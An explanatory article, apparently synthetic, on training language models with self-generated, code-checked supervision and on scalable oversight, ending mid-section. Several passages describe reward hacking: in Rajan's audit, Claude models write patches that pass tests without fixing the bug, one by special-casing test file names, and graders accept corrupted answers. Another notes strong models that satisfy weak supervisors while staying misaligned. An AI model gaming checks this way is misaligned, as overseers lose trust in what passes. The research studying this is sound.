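# Training language models on supervision they generate themselves and check by running code

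## Background on training labels, oversight and program checks

A large language model first learns to predict text. A later stage, post-training, teaches it to do what its users ask. This stage needs supervision, meaning a signal that separates good answers from bad ones. People used to provide nearly all of that signal by writing sample answers or comparing answers a model had produced. Language models now produce much of it. When a computer can test an answer, the model can also write the test, and an interpreter (the software that executes a program) runs it to check the answer.

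Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and adds: "Keep your response under 20 characters in length." A one-line program can decide whether a reply complies:

```
def evaluate(response):
    return len(response) < 20
```

*Self-Play with Execution Feedback* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduces AutoIF, a method from Alibaba's Qwen team for training models to follow instructions. It uses programs called verification functions, which take a response and return true if the response satisfies a stated constraint. The paper introduces the method with a length limit as the constraint. If a model is asked for the capital of Australia, a function that checks this limit passes "Canberra", which has 8 characters, and fails "The capital of Australia is Canberra.", which has 37. It also passes "Sydney", which is the wrong answer, because it measures only length.

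### Who supplies the supervision

Training a language model on checked answers requires a task (the user's request), an answer (a candidate reply), a checker (any procedure that accepts or rejects the answer) and a training rule (the formula that turns the verdict into a change in the model's parameters). People, models and programs can supply these four parts in almost any combination, and the combination determines what a training result proves.

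In the classic arrangement, people supply most of the supervision. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The prompts came from OpenAI's customers and about 40 contractors. The contractors wrote sample answers to about 13,000 prompts and ranked models' answers to 33,000. OpenAI then trained a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer a labeler would prefer, and used it to check answers to 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times larger.

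A person can write a checker for a 20-character limit once, and a computer can then apply it to any number of answers, so nobody needs to rank them. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) took instructions from an existing dataset, attached constraints from a published list, and paired each type of constraint with a ready-made verification function. AutoIF automates more of this work. Starting from a few handwritten examples, a language model writes new constraints, the verification functions, the tests of those functions, and the answers. The checker is therefore only as good as the model's code. One function that Dong and colleagues print, for a limit of "under twenty words", accepts a reply of exactly twenty words.

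### How a verdict changes the model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and a training rule changes these probabilities. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, writes the common rules as a single formula that gives each answer a coefficient. A positive coefficient raises the answer's probability, a negative one lowers it, and zero leaves it unchanged.

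Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) sets the coefficient to 1 for every answer in the training set, so the model learns to copy all of them. What the model learns therefore depends on which answers are in the set, and a checker can select them. In rejection sampling, the developer samples many replies to the 20-character request, runs the program on each, and fine-tunes only on those that pass. "Canberra" passes and the 37-character sentence fails, so the model never trains on its mistake. The results also depend on which version of the model wrote the samples. In the *DeepSeekMath* experiments, samples from the current model worked about as well as samples from the starting model early in training, and clearly better later on.

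Preference pairs put the failures to use. A pair holds two answers to one prompt, a preferred one and a rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a model can learn from such pairs without a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, minimises this loss for each pair:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(\beta d), \qquad d = \log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} - \log\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}$$

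Here a is the preferred answer, b is the rejected one, and π(a) is the probability that the model in training, π, gives to a after reading the prompt. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy from before training, and d measures how much more training has raised the probability of a than that of b. The logistic function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the constant β controls how far the model may drift from the copy. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket equals 0 and the loss is about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of "Canberra" and halves that of the long sentence, the bracket rises to 0.42 and the loss falls to 0.51, with β at 0.3, the value that Dong and colleagues chose. Each training step gives the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round.

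In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes answers, a checker scores them, and the training rule reinforces those that score well. Lambert and colleagues introduced the term reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for the version in which an automatic check gives a fixed reward if the answer passes and 0 if it does not. They set the reward at 10, though the usual choice is 1. They trained on about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems and half requests with constraints that code can check. Their 8-billion-parameter model rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 81.1% to 82.4% on IFEval, a benchmark of code-checkable constraints. The 70-billion-parameter model did not improve on GSM8K, where it already scored 93.5%.

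RLVR has since become the basis of most open reasoning models, according to a review of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*. Its best-known training rule is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath*. The policy writes a group of G answers to the same prompt, and each answer i with reward r_i receives an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

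Here m is the mean of the group's G rewards and s is their standard deviation.

Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. PPO, an older method, needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the policy's expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves the memory the second network would take up.

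Suppose the program scores four replies to the 20-character request as 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. Rewards of 10 and 0 would give the same advantages. If only the first reply passes, the mean drops to 0.25 and the standard deviation to 0.43. The success then gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one.

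If all four replies pass, every difference from the mean is 0 and so is the standard deviation, which makes the formula 0 divided by 0. Standard implementations set the advantage to zero in this case, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward then contributes no gradient, leaving only a separate penalty for drifting from a reference model, if the developers use one. The same happens when all four replies fail, or in any other group with identical rewards.

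Groups in which every answer gets the same reward are common. If each answer passes independently with probability p, all G rewards agree with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For groups of four, that is 12.5% when the policy passes half the time and about 66% when it passes one time in ten. With the 64 answers per question used in *DeepSeekMath*, the 66% falls to about 0.1%. But groups that large take a lot of computation, and a task that the policy always or never solves gives no gradient at any group size. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that 85% of groups carried no gradient at the worst point of training. A useful task is therefore one that the policy sometimes solves and sometimes fails, which is harder to arrange when the policy has to invent the tasks itself.

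The formula also does not correct for errors in the rewards, so if the checker accepts a wrong answer, GRPO reinforces it exactly as it would a right one. Gupta and Joshi make this point about any reward of this kind.

### Why human labels became the bottleneck

All of these rules work with human verdicts, but they need a very large number of them. The reinforcement learning run in *DeepSeekMath* used about 144,000 questions with 64 answers to each, so a single pass would require about 9.2 million verdicts. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) estimates that human preference data costs $1.30 a sample. At that rate, one pass would cost roughly $12 million, and the policy would have changed by the end of it.

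Human labels can be worth their price. *Human or Synthetic?* compared human and synthetic preference data at equal cost. Synthetic data led at small budgets, but human data caught up on helpfulness as spending grew. A gap remained on summarization.

Training models on difficult subjects requires expensive experts. Recruiters for AI laboratories now advertise rates of $400 an hour for lawyers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature on this labour market, explains that software avoided this problem because a computer can check whether code compiles and prints the right output. There is no objective test of whether a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy is good. AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write detailed grading criteria for this kind of work.

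Human ability is the other limit, and more money would not remove it. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues considered quite high for such a complex task. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) distinguishes careless mistakes, which better working conditions can reduce, from the harder problem that people can give poor feedback on difficult examples even with perfect information and plenty of time. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs*, add that the limits of cost and ability compound. As models approach the level of ordinary annotators, a useful label requires a more skilled and more expensive annotator, and it improves the model less.

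Scalable oversight is the general problem of supervising AI systems reliably when direct human judgement is too scarce or too weak for the task. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) described it as a lack of time to judge every training example. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) considered systems that may outperform their supervisors.

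One response is to delegate the judging to another model. In its 2025 account of its safety strategy, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind expects this to extend oversight to vastly more inputs, but warns that cheap judges will be less accurate than expensive oversight and typically weaker than the systems they judge. AutoIF instead has the model write a program that does much of the judging when it is run. Dong and colleagues write that, for instructions that code can check, supervision "can be self-generated through scalable oversight with LLMs and execution feedback". LLMs are large language models, and execution feedback is any information from running a program, such as an error message or a failed test.

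That statement contains several claims, and some can be true while others are false. The model has to invent tasks worth training on and write checkers that match them. Running the checkers has to add something that the model's own judgement lacks. Training on the results has to improve the skill itself, not just the model's ability to satisfy the checker. People also disagree about whether this method counts as scalable oversight.

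### Self-alignment and strong-to-weak distillation

"Self-generated" data can also train a model other than the one that wrote it. Dong and colleagues tried both self-alignment, in which a model trains on data it wrote and filtered itself, and strong-to-weak distillation, in which a weaker model trains on data that a stronger one wrote and filtered. The table gives their results after SFT and repeated rounds of DPO on fresh samples. The IFEval column reports prompt-level accuracy under the more lenient of the benchmark's two scoring modes. FollowBench contains more open-ended instructions, which need a strong model as judge.

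| Model in training | Source of the data | IFEval, before and after | FollowBench, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | Qwen2-72B | 43.6 → 46.6 | 52.3 → 56.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | GPT-4 | 43.6 → 59.5 | 52.3 → 55.7 |
| Qwen2-72B | itself | 80.4 → 82.3 | 62.9 → 67.5 |
| LLaMA3-70B | itself | 83.8 → 85.6 | 60.9 → 66.5 |

The only large gain in the table, almost 16 points on IFEval, came from distillation from GPT-4. Self-alignment added just under 2 points, but the large models started above 80% and had less room to improve. The two rows for Qwen2-7B give a fairer comparison because only the source of the data changes. GPT-4's data added 16 points, compared with 3 from Qwen2-72B's. GPT-4 also produced more training data, but quantity cannot explain much of the difference, since 1/64 of its preference pairs already brought Qwen2-7B to nearly 55%. Oddly, the data from Qwen2-72B did slightly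 better on FollowBench.

Only the bottom two rows are evidence on whether a model can supervise itself, because a gain from distillation shows only that a strong model's abilities can pass through the pipeline into a weaker one. Even in those two rows, the model had outside help. People wrote the seed instructions, the user queries came from a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and a separate small model screened out checkers that contradicted their instructions.

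## What scalable oversight means when the overseer is a language model

Researchers use the term scalable oversight for two different problems. One is how people can supervise a system that is better at the task than they are. The other is how to produce reliable training signals without paying people to label the data. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, gives the two corresponding limits of human labelling, ability and cost, as the reasons for scalable oversight. AutoIF mainly addresses cost. A program that counts characters saves a lot of labour, but anyone could have done the counting, so its success is weak evidence about supervising a system that knows more than its supervisors.

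### Supervising a stronger system

The 2016 definition of scalable oversight concerns limits on the supervisor's time. Suppose a developer is training a robot to clean an office. The ideal reward would come from a user who inspects the room for hours, but nobody can do that after every attempt, so the robot has to learn from signs that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. Bowman and colleagues shifted the emphasis to ability, since the supervised system may be better than people at most of what the task requires. The supervision should still work when the model knows things that people do not, and even when it is trying to mislead them.

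No such systems existed in 2022, so Bowman and colleagues used a design called sandwiching, which Cotra had proposed a year earlier. Researchers pick a task that the model does better than ordinary participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers out of the model without expert help, and the experts then mark the results. In the trial, participants answered 100 exam questions and 100 questions about 5,000-word stories that they had five minutes to read. They could question an unreliable chatbot in any way they liked, and their answers were marked with an answer key instead of by experts. With the chatbot's help, they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. These figures exclude one of the five participants on each task, who had beaten the model unaided.

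In this design the chatbot advises and a person decides every answer. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) also leaves the decisions to people, in software projects. A user who wants a website but cannot write a specification answers a series of small multiple-choice questions, with "don't know" and "don't care" as options, and a model turns the answers into a requirements document. With GPT-5, the documents met 67% of the user's requirements, compared with 50% after a free-form conversation. But in the main experiment DeepSeek-R1 simulated the users and another model graded the documents, so most of the evidence does not come from real users.

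Some researchers have dropped the human from the definition of scalable oversight. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) describes it as "the process by which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones". In a nested version, a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one. People would have to establish trust in the first model, and the oversight of every later model would depend on that trust.

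### Producing training signals without human labels

In their survey, Cao and colleagues call the other problem automated alignment, which aims to build "scalable and high-quality alignment systems with minimal human intervention". Two of the survey's authors worked at Alibaba, whose Qwen team published AutoIF the same year. The survey sorts methods by the source of their training signal. A method can rely on an assumption (for example, that a model's most frequent answer is probably right), copy another model's behaviour, use another model's feedback, or use feedback from the environment, which includes external tools such as interpreters.

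People still write the principles or seed examples that the model builds on, and they set the cut-offs. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had models score their own answers from 1 to 10 and used a cut-off of 8 because it worked best. People also have to audit the results, and Cao and colleagues consider human oversight crucial for keeping automated systems within ethical limits. But these decisions apply to the pipeline as a whole, and its developer may never read a single answer, whereas participants in the sandwiching trial approved each one.

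Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models*, use the term scalable oversight for both powerful models that supply the feedback and critics that help human annotators. Between 2022 and 2026, researchers tried several arrangements that fall between these two and differ in how much of the judging a person still does.

### From helping the judge to replacing the judge

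Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarise passages and to criticise summaries (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). In one example, the summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the model's critique was that the setting is a video game. Human labelers read the passage, the summary and the model's critiques, then decided which flaws to report. They found about 50% more flaws with the critiques than without. Larger models were better at criticising their own summaries, even though the flaws in those summaries were harder to find. The models also seemed to detect some bad answers whose flaws they couldn't explain, which limits how much they can help a human judge.

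In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained a model to be harmless without any human labels of harm. They first had the model criticise and rewrite its own answers. For example, when asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app, then rewrote this answer as a refusal that mentioned privacy and the law. They fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model was given a request, two answers and one written principle, and chose the better answer. They trained a preference model on these choices, which supplied the reward for reinforcement learning.

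People wrote the roughly ten principles, in a way Bai and colleagues call "fairly ad hoc", and a few worked examples. Crowdworkers supplied many of the harmful requests and all the labels for helpfulness. They also compared the finished models and preferred this one to those trained on human labels of harm.

OpenAI returned to human feedback to train its critic, CriticGPT. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, describe each bug, and then rank several critiques of the altered code. They trained a reward model to predict the rankings and used it to train the critic. Planting the bug spares the human judge from having to work out whether an obscure complaint about unfamiliar code is correct.

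CriticGPT takes a question and the code written to answer it, and comments on lines that may be faulty. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. It also caught more inserted bugs than contractors did, although they had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent around 50 minutes on each example and could run the code. CriticGPT had an advantage in that comparison because it was trained mostly on inserted bugs. It also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors who edited its critiques caught about as many real bugs as CriticGPT did alone, and reported fewer false ones.

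A self-rewarding model judges its own answers during training. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on seed data, then prompted it to score its own answers and used the scores for repeated DPO training. People supplied the seed data and the judging prompt, but no person ranked the model's answers for DPO. The trained model outperformed Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an early GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard that also uses a model as judge. Yuan and colleagues found that the model's ability to judge improved along with its answers. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that later researchers also had models evaluate their own judgements, and that self-rewarding methods had done poorly in mathematics, where a fluent answer can be wrong.

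### A weak critic for a stronger model

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the overseer an easier task. A weak model reads the question and the strong model's answer, then suggests a direction for revision, such as checking a boundary case or a missing condition. The strong model then writes a new answer. The weak model does not have to solve the problem or decide whether an answer is right.

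They first tested this without any training, on graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), IFEval and 60 problems from the AIME mathematics competition. The table gives the percentage of questions solved in a single attempt and the percentage solved in at least one of 16 attempts.

| Test | Strong model | Weak critic | One attempt: alone → with critique | Any of 16: alone → with critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
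| GPQA Diamond | Phi-4, 14B | Phi-4-mini, 3.8B | 50.5 → 52.0 | 83.8 → 90.4 |
| IFEval | Phi-4, 14B | Phi-4-mini, 3.8B | 61.6 → 72.1 | 77.8 → 90.8 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-1.7B | 71.7 → 75.0 | 86.7 → 90.0 |

The weak model solves only 40% of the AIME problems in one attempt, yet its critiques coincide with a gain of two problems out of 60 for a model that solves 72%. That gain may come from the second try the strong model gets whenever it receives a critique, since the study has no condition in which it revises without one. Jin and colleagues did test deliberately bad critiques, choosing, where possible, ones that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one. On GPQA Diamond these wiped out the gain over 16 attempts, so the content of the critique matters there. On IFEval the strong model still reached 88.0%, about 10 points above its score without revision, which suggests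 that much of the benefit came from trying again.

The second experiment trained the strong model so that it would no longer need the critic. It writes eight answers to each question, the weak model criticises each one, and the strong model revises. The developers keep a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful. For a question x, an original answer y and a critique c that passes, training then reduces

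$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\;\|\;\pi(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here y_{<t} is the part of the answer before its t-th token (a word or part of a word), and the KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The distribution on the right comes from a frozen copy of the strong model that has the critique in its prompt. The one on the left comes from the model in training, which doesn't have the critique but learns to predict each token as if the critique were in its prompt.

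With 2,500 training examples, Phi-4's average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. The science result is much weaker. Qwen3-4B trained on 129 GPQA questions with critiques from Qwen3-1.7B, and its accuracy on 121 other GPQA questions rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the last round. The peak is the highest of ten checkpoint scores on those 121 questions, so it probably overstates the improvement.

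The filter also limits what the study shows about oversight, because keeping only the critiques that lead to correct answers requires knowing those answers. Jin and colleagues present the method for cases where reliable labels may be unavailable, but their training runs depend on such labels.

### Whether AI laboratories use scalable oversight

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield wrote in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) that there is no documented case of frontier laboratories using scalable oversight protocols in production. They had just quoted the 2016 and 2022 definitions, so they meant protocols that help people supervise more than their time or ability would otherwise allow. In that sense, the claim is consistent with the studies above, which are all experiments. CriticGPT comes closest to an exception, since it found hundreds of errors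 in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked "flawless".

If scalable oversight includes automated training signals, the claim is false. Huang and colleagues cite Anthropic's use of AI feedback as the reward in reinforcement learning, and automatic checks now supply the reward for most open reasoning models.

Models also oversee other models' research inside the laboratories. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, who goes by the pseudonym roon, as having "no choice" but to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read what another has produced. A generation or so earlier, people still read the code. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of output may overwhelm human oversight long before any single piece is too hard for an expert to understand. This is the 2016 problem of scarce time. Having another model do the reading does not restore the human understanding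 that Bodkin and colleagues want laboratories to test.

### Why a judge no stronger than the policy can help

A checker does not have to be able to produce good answers. It only has to accept good answers more often than bad ones. Song and colleagues measure this ability with the generation-verification gap. For a model f that writes answers and a model g that checks them,

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f_g) - J(f)$$

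where J(f) is the average score of f's answers and J(f_g) is the average after reweighting them by g's verdicts. If the verdicts are simply accept or reject, and a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the gap is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. The two models can be the same.

Suppose a model answers each question correctly 40% of the time, and its checker accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the checker accepts 36 of the 40 right ones and 12 of the 60 wrong ones. So 36 of the 48 accepted answers, or 75%, are correct, and the gap between that and the model's original 40% is 35 points.

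Suppose the checker shares the model's misconceptions and accepts 90% of the wrong answers too. It then accepts 36 right answers and 54 wrong ones, so 40% of the accepted answers are correct and the gap is zero. The checker still accepts as many right answers as before, so a developer who tested it only on right answers would not notice the difference. If it accepted 90% of wrong answers but only 50% of right ones, 27% of the accepted answers would be correct, and training on them would make the model worse.

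A stricter checker can reject more answers without making the accepted ones more accurate. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are right. If a checker accepts 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, 75% of the accepted answers are correct. A stricter checker that accepts 9% of the right answers and 2% of the wrong ones gives the same 75%, but the model has to write ten times as many answers to fill the same training set.

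Song and colleagues list three conditions for improvement. The model's answers to a question must vary in quality, because a filter cannot find a correct answer that the model never writes. The checker's verdicts must carry information about correctness. Training must also teach the model to reproduce the accepted answers faithfully. For example, if a model starts at 40% accuracy, 75% of the accepted answers are correct, and training loses at most 5 percentage points of that, the model's accuracy rises to at least 70%.

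They measured the gap on several families of models that had not been post-trained, with 128 answers to each question. On mathematics problems, the smallest models had a gap of zero or below with nearly every checking method, while medium and large models had a positive gap when they reasoned before giving a verdict. Real gaps can be far smaller than 35 points. For Qwen2-72B, the three checking methods in one comparison gave gaps between 2.1 and 2.5 points. On trivia questions, the gap stayed below 1 point at every size, since a model that has not learned a fact has little to check an answer against.

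A task can be easy to check and still be too hard for some language models to check. Verifying a completed Sudoku grid takes far less computation than solving one, yet on 4-by-4 puzzles only the largest Qwen2 model benefited from filtering, which raised its accuracy by 17 points from 8.8%. The 7-billion-parameter model gained nothing, although a few lines of code would check the same grid without error.

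### Self-preference and shared errors

A model that oversees itself may repeat or amplify its own faults. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites findings that model judges agree well with human preferences overall but favour answers for their position, their length or because the judge wrote them. A judge's preference for its own answers distorts a comparison between two models, but it does less harm when the judge wrote every candidate. If the judge adds one point to each, their order stays the same. The extra point also disappears from the advantages in GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward. It can still lift an answer over a fixed cut-off, however. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the most common score that models gave their own answers was 10 out of 10, and a cut-off can't separate answers that share the same score.

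Shared errors are more damaging because the flaw that led the model to write a wrong answer also leads the checker to accept it. Using one model for both jobs makes shared errors more likely. Saunders and colleagues trained the summariser and the critic as a single model so that the critic could detect any mistake the summariser could detect. By the same logic, the critic will probably miss any mistake that the summariser cannot detect.

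Repeated training can then strengthen a shared error. When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on their own filtered answers, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, regardless of model size. The models became more accurate on a single attempt but less likely to produce at least one correct answer in many attempts. Song and colleagues suggest that the models failed to recognise rare correct answers, rejected them, and settled on wrong ones.

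A model's errors as a writer and as a checker overlap only in part. If they overlapped completely, the positive gaps in mathematics would be impossible. Different ways of checking also fail on different answers. When Song and colleagues kept only the answers that passed three kinds of check by the same model, the gap for Qwen2-72B was 3.7 points, compared with 2.5 for the best single check. A more capable checker widens the gap, while a more capable writer narrows it because the remaining errors are harder to spot. Having a small model check a larger one therefore does not always help.

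These figures are all averages over the answers a model writes now, and training changes those answers. Zhang and colleagues point out that good average performance can hide systematic failures, which the model under review could exploit. Jin and colleagues cite one such pattern, in which strong models satisfy a weak supervisor on prompts the supervisor understands but remain misaligned on the others. Bai and colleagues had already argued for AI supervision on the condition that the supervisor stays aligned and keeps pace with the system it supervises, and a positive gap on today's answers does not establish that it will do either.

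The most direct way to break the overlap is to use information from outside the model. CriticGPT started from the same checkpoint as ChatGPT, but it was trained on bugs that people had planted and could describe. Jin and colleagues' filter used known answers. A review cited by Zhang and colleagues found that models do not reliably correct themselves on general tasks using only their own feedback. A program that a model writes to check an answer may contain the model's misconceptions, but the interpreter that runs the program does not have them.

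## What running code adds to a model's own judgement

A unit test pairs an input with an expected result. The interpreter runs the program on the input, and an automatic comparison checks whether the actual result matches the expected one. When a model writes both the program and the test, only the actual result comes from outside the model. Running the code therefore shows what the program does on that input, but the expected result still depends on the model's judgement of what the program should do.

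### The oracle problem

Software testers call whatever supplies the right answer to a test an oracle, and the difficulty of finding one is the oracle problem. Running code does not solve it. In an example from Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, GPT-4o had to write a function that takes a list of distinct numbers and returns the largest position at which a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. Its program searched backwards from the end of the list and was correct. GPT-4o also wrote this test:

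```
assert can_arrange([5, 4, 3, 2, 1]) == 1
```

Python counts positions from 0, so the last number in the list is at position 4. That number is smaller than the one before it, so the right answer is 4, which the program returned. The program failed the test only because the expected result was wrong. GPT-4o then read the failure report and rewrote the program to search from the front, so that it returned 1. The new program is wrong, but it passes the faulty test and both examples in the task description.

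Chen and colleagues measured how often this happens by having four models write ten tests for each problem in HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python problems with reference solutions. On HumanEval, 97.6% of GPT-4o's test inputs were valid and 89.8% of its expected results were correct, but 59.1% of its sets of ten tests had no wrong results. If the errors fell at random, about 34% of the sets would have none, so the errors must cluster on particular problems. A model that misreads a task would produce this pattern by getting several tests wrong in the same way. With twenty tests per problem, the share of sets without a wrong result fell to 48.2%.

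### What each kind of result establishes

The table lists five results that a computer can produce about a program, from the weakest to the strongest.

| Result | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The program runs | The code is valid and does not crash on this input | Almost everything else: a function that always returns −1 also runs |
| It gives an output | What the program does on this input | What it should do |
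| It passes a set of tests | It gives the expected results on the tested inputs | Its behaviour on other inputs, and whether the expected results are right |
| It passes tests that also catch deliberately altered programs | The tests are sensitive to small bugs | Bugs unlike the alterations, and whether the expected results are right |
| A proof checker accepts a proof that it meets a formal specification | It meets the specification on every input covered | Whether the specification says what its writer intended |

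### How much a passed test proves

Passing a few tests is weak evidence that a program is correct, even if people wrote the tests. HumanEval has 164 problems, with an average of 9.6 tests each. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) raised that average to 764. ChatGPT wrote around 30 inputs for each problem, and an ordinary program produced many more by altering them, for example by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. A reference solution computed the expected results, so no model had to predict them.

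GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% on the original tests to 76.2% on the expanded set. Across 26 models, the largest relative drop was 19.3% with one sampled attempt at each problem and 28.9% with 100. One incorrect program that passed the original tests was ChatGPT's code for returning the common elements of two lists in sorted order. It sorted the elements and then converted the result to a set, which does not preserve order.

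People also make oracle errors. Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions (11%) and rewrote them. One solution, meant to check whether a date is valid, rejected 31 December 1999, and none of the original tests exposed the mistake.

Larger test suites can be wrong too. MBPP problems have about three tests each, and an expanded version adds about 105. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) sampled programs from a small coding model before training it, and 15.3% of those that passed the original tests failed the added ones. A separate audit covered all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests during training but failed the added ones. Only 47.6% were definitely wrong, with a 95% interval from 36.4% to 60.5%, which is wide because the failures cluster on particular tasks. Most of the others failed because an added test rejected correct code, used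 an invalid input, accepted only one convention or hit a resource limit. In the same audit on two other model families, 45.4% and 62.8% were definitely wrong.

Larger programming tasks have similar gaps. In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a real bug report from an open-source Python project and writes a patch that must pass the project's tests. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 for patches that would pass the tests without fixing the problem. On 11 of 49 tasks (22.4%), it produced at least one patch that passed but behaved differently from the reference patch. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8% of the tasks. One of Sonnet 4's patches set encryption variables only for the exact file names that appear in the tests.

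These rates depend on what counts as wrong and on what the attacker knows. A patch that behaves differently from the reference may still be an acceptable fix. If only differences on inputs described in the bug report count, the rates fall to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5. Both models also saw the first 30 lines of the reference patch, which a model in training would not see. Without those lines, Sonnet 5.5's rate fell from 57.8% to 32.0%. The benchmark's tests can also be too strict. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard tasks, which found that the tests for at least 59.4% of them rejected correct solutions.

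Having a model write stricter tests can mean that fewer wrong patches are accepted but more correct ones are rejected. Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 for tests that would block the wrong patches and ran each test on the reference patch. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference patch, so they would have rejected a correct fix. Some imported code from the wrong place, and one asserted the opposite of the documented behaviour. The 61.9% figure comes from only 11 tasks. It is a share of tests, so it is not directly comparable with the 22.4%, which is a share of tasks.

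In the same experiment, a model judge read the new tests and decided which ones would block a wrong patch. Running the tests gave a clear answer on 61 of its positive verdicts, and 30 of those verdicts were wrong. In one run, the judge counted 7 of 8 tasks as repaired, but execution confirmed only 1.

Running the code could expose these errors because Rajan had a reference patch to check against. Later audits used the same kind of check to produce working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in a public training set. But a model that invents its own tasks has no trusted solution to run its tests on.

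### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures how well a set of tests catches bugs. The tester automatically makes many copies of a correct program, called mutants, each with one small bug, such as `<` changed to `<=`. The score is the share of mutants that fail at least one test.

For example, a mutant of GPT-4o's original program might stop its backwards search one step early and never look at position 1. It would still pass both examples in the task description and return the right answer for the list 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. But it would fail on the list 2, 1, returning −1 when the right answer is 1.

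Liu and colleagues used mutants to shrink their expanded HumanEval set, keeping about 11 tests per problem that together caught every mutant the full set caught. GPT-4 scored 82.9% on these tests, compared with 88.4% on the original tests and 76.2% on the full set, so the selected tests caught less than half of the wrong programs that the full set caught and the original tests missed. A second selection, based on wrong programs written by other models instead of mutants, kept about 14 tests per problem and lowered GPT-4's score to 78.7%. Models' mistakes are evidently not much like the one-symbol alterations in mutants.

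A good mutation score also doesn't show whether the starting program is right. If a model misunderstands a task, writes a wrong program and records that program's outputs as the expected results, the tests may catch every mutant and still reject a correct solution.

Testers can alter outputs as well as code. Rajan took reference answers to 40 scientific tasks, corrupted them by scaling, shuffling or deleting values, and submitted them to the tasks' graders. Five graders each accepted a clearly wrong answer. One gave full marks to tables whose key values were no longer numbers, because it checked only the number of rows and the minimum value. Models had failed to cheat these five graders in a single attempt.

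### Formal specifications and what people meant

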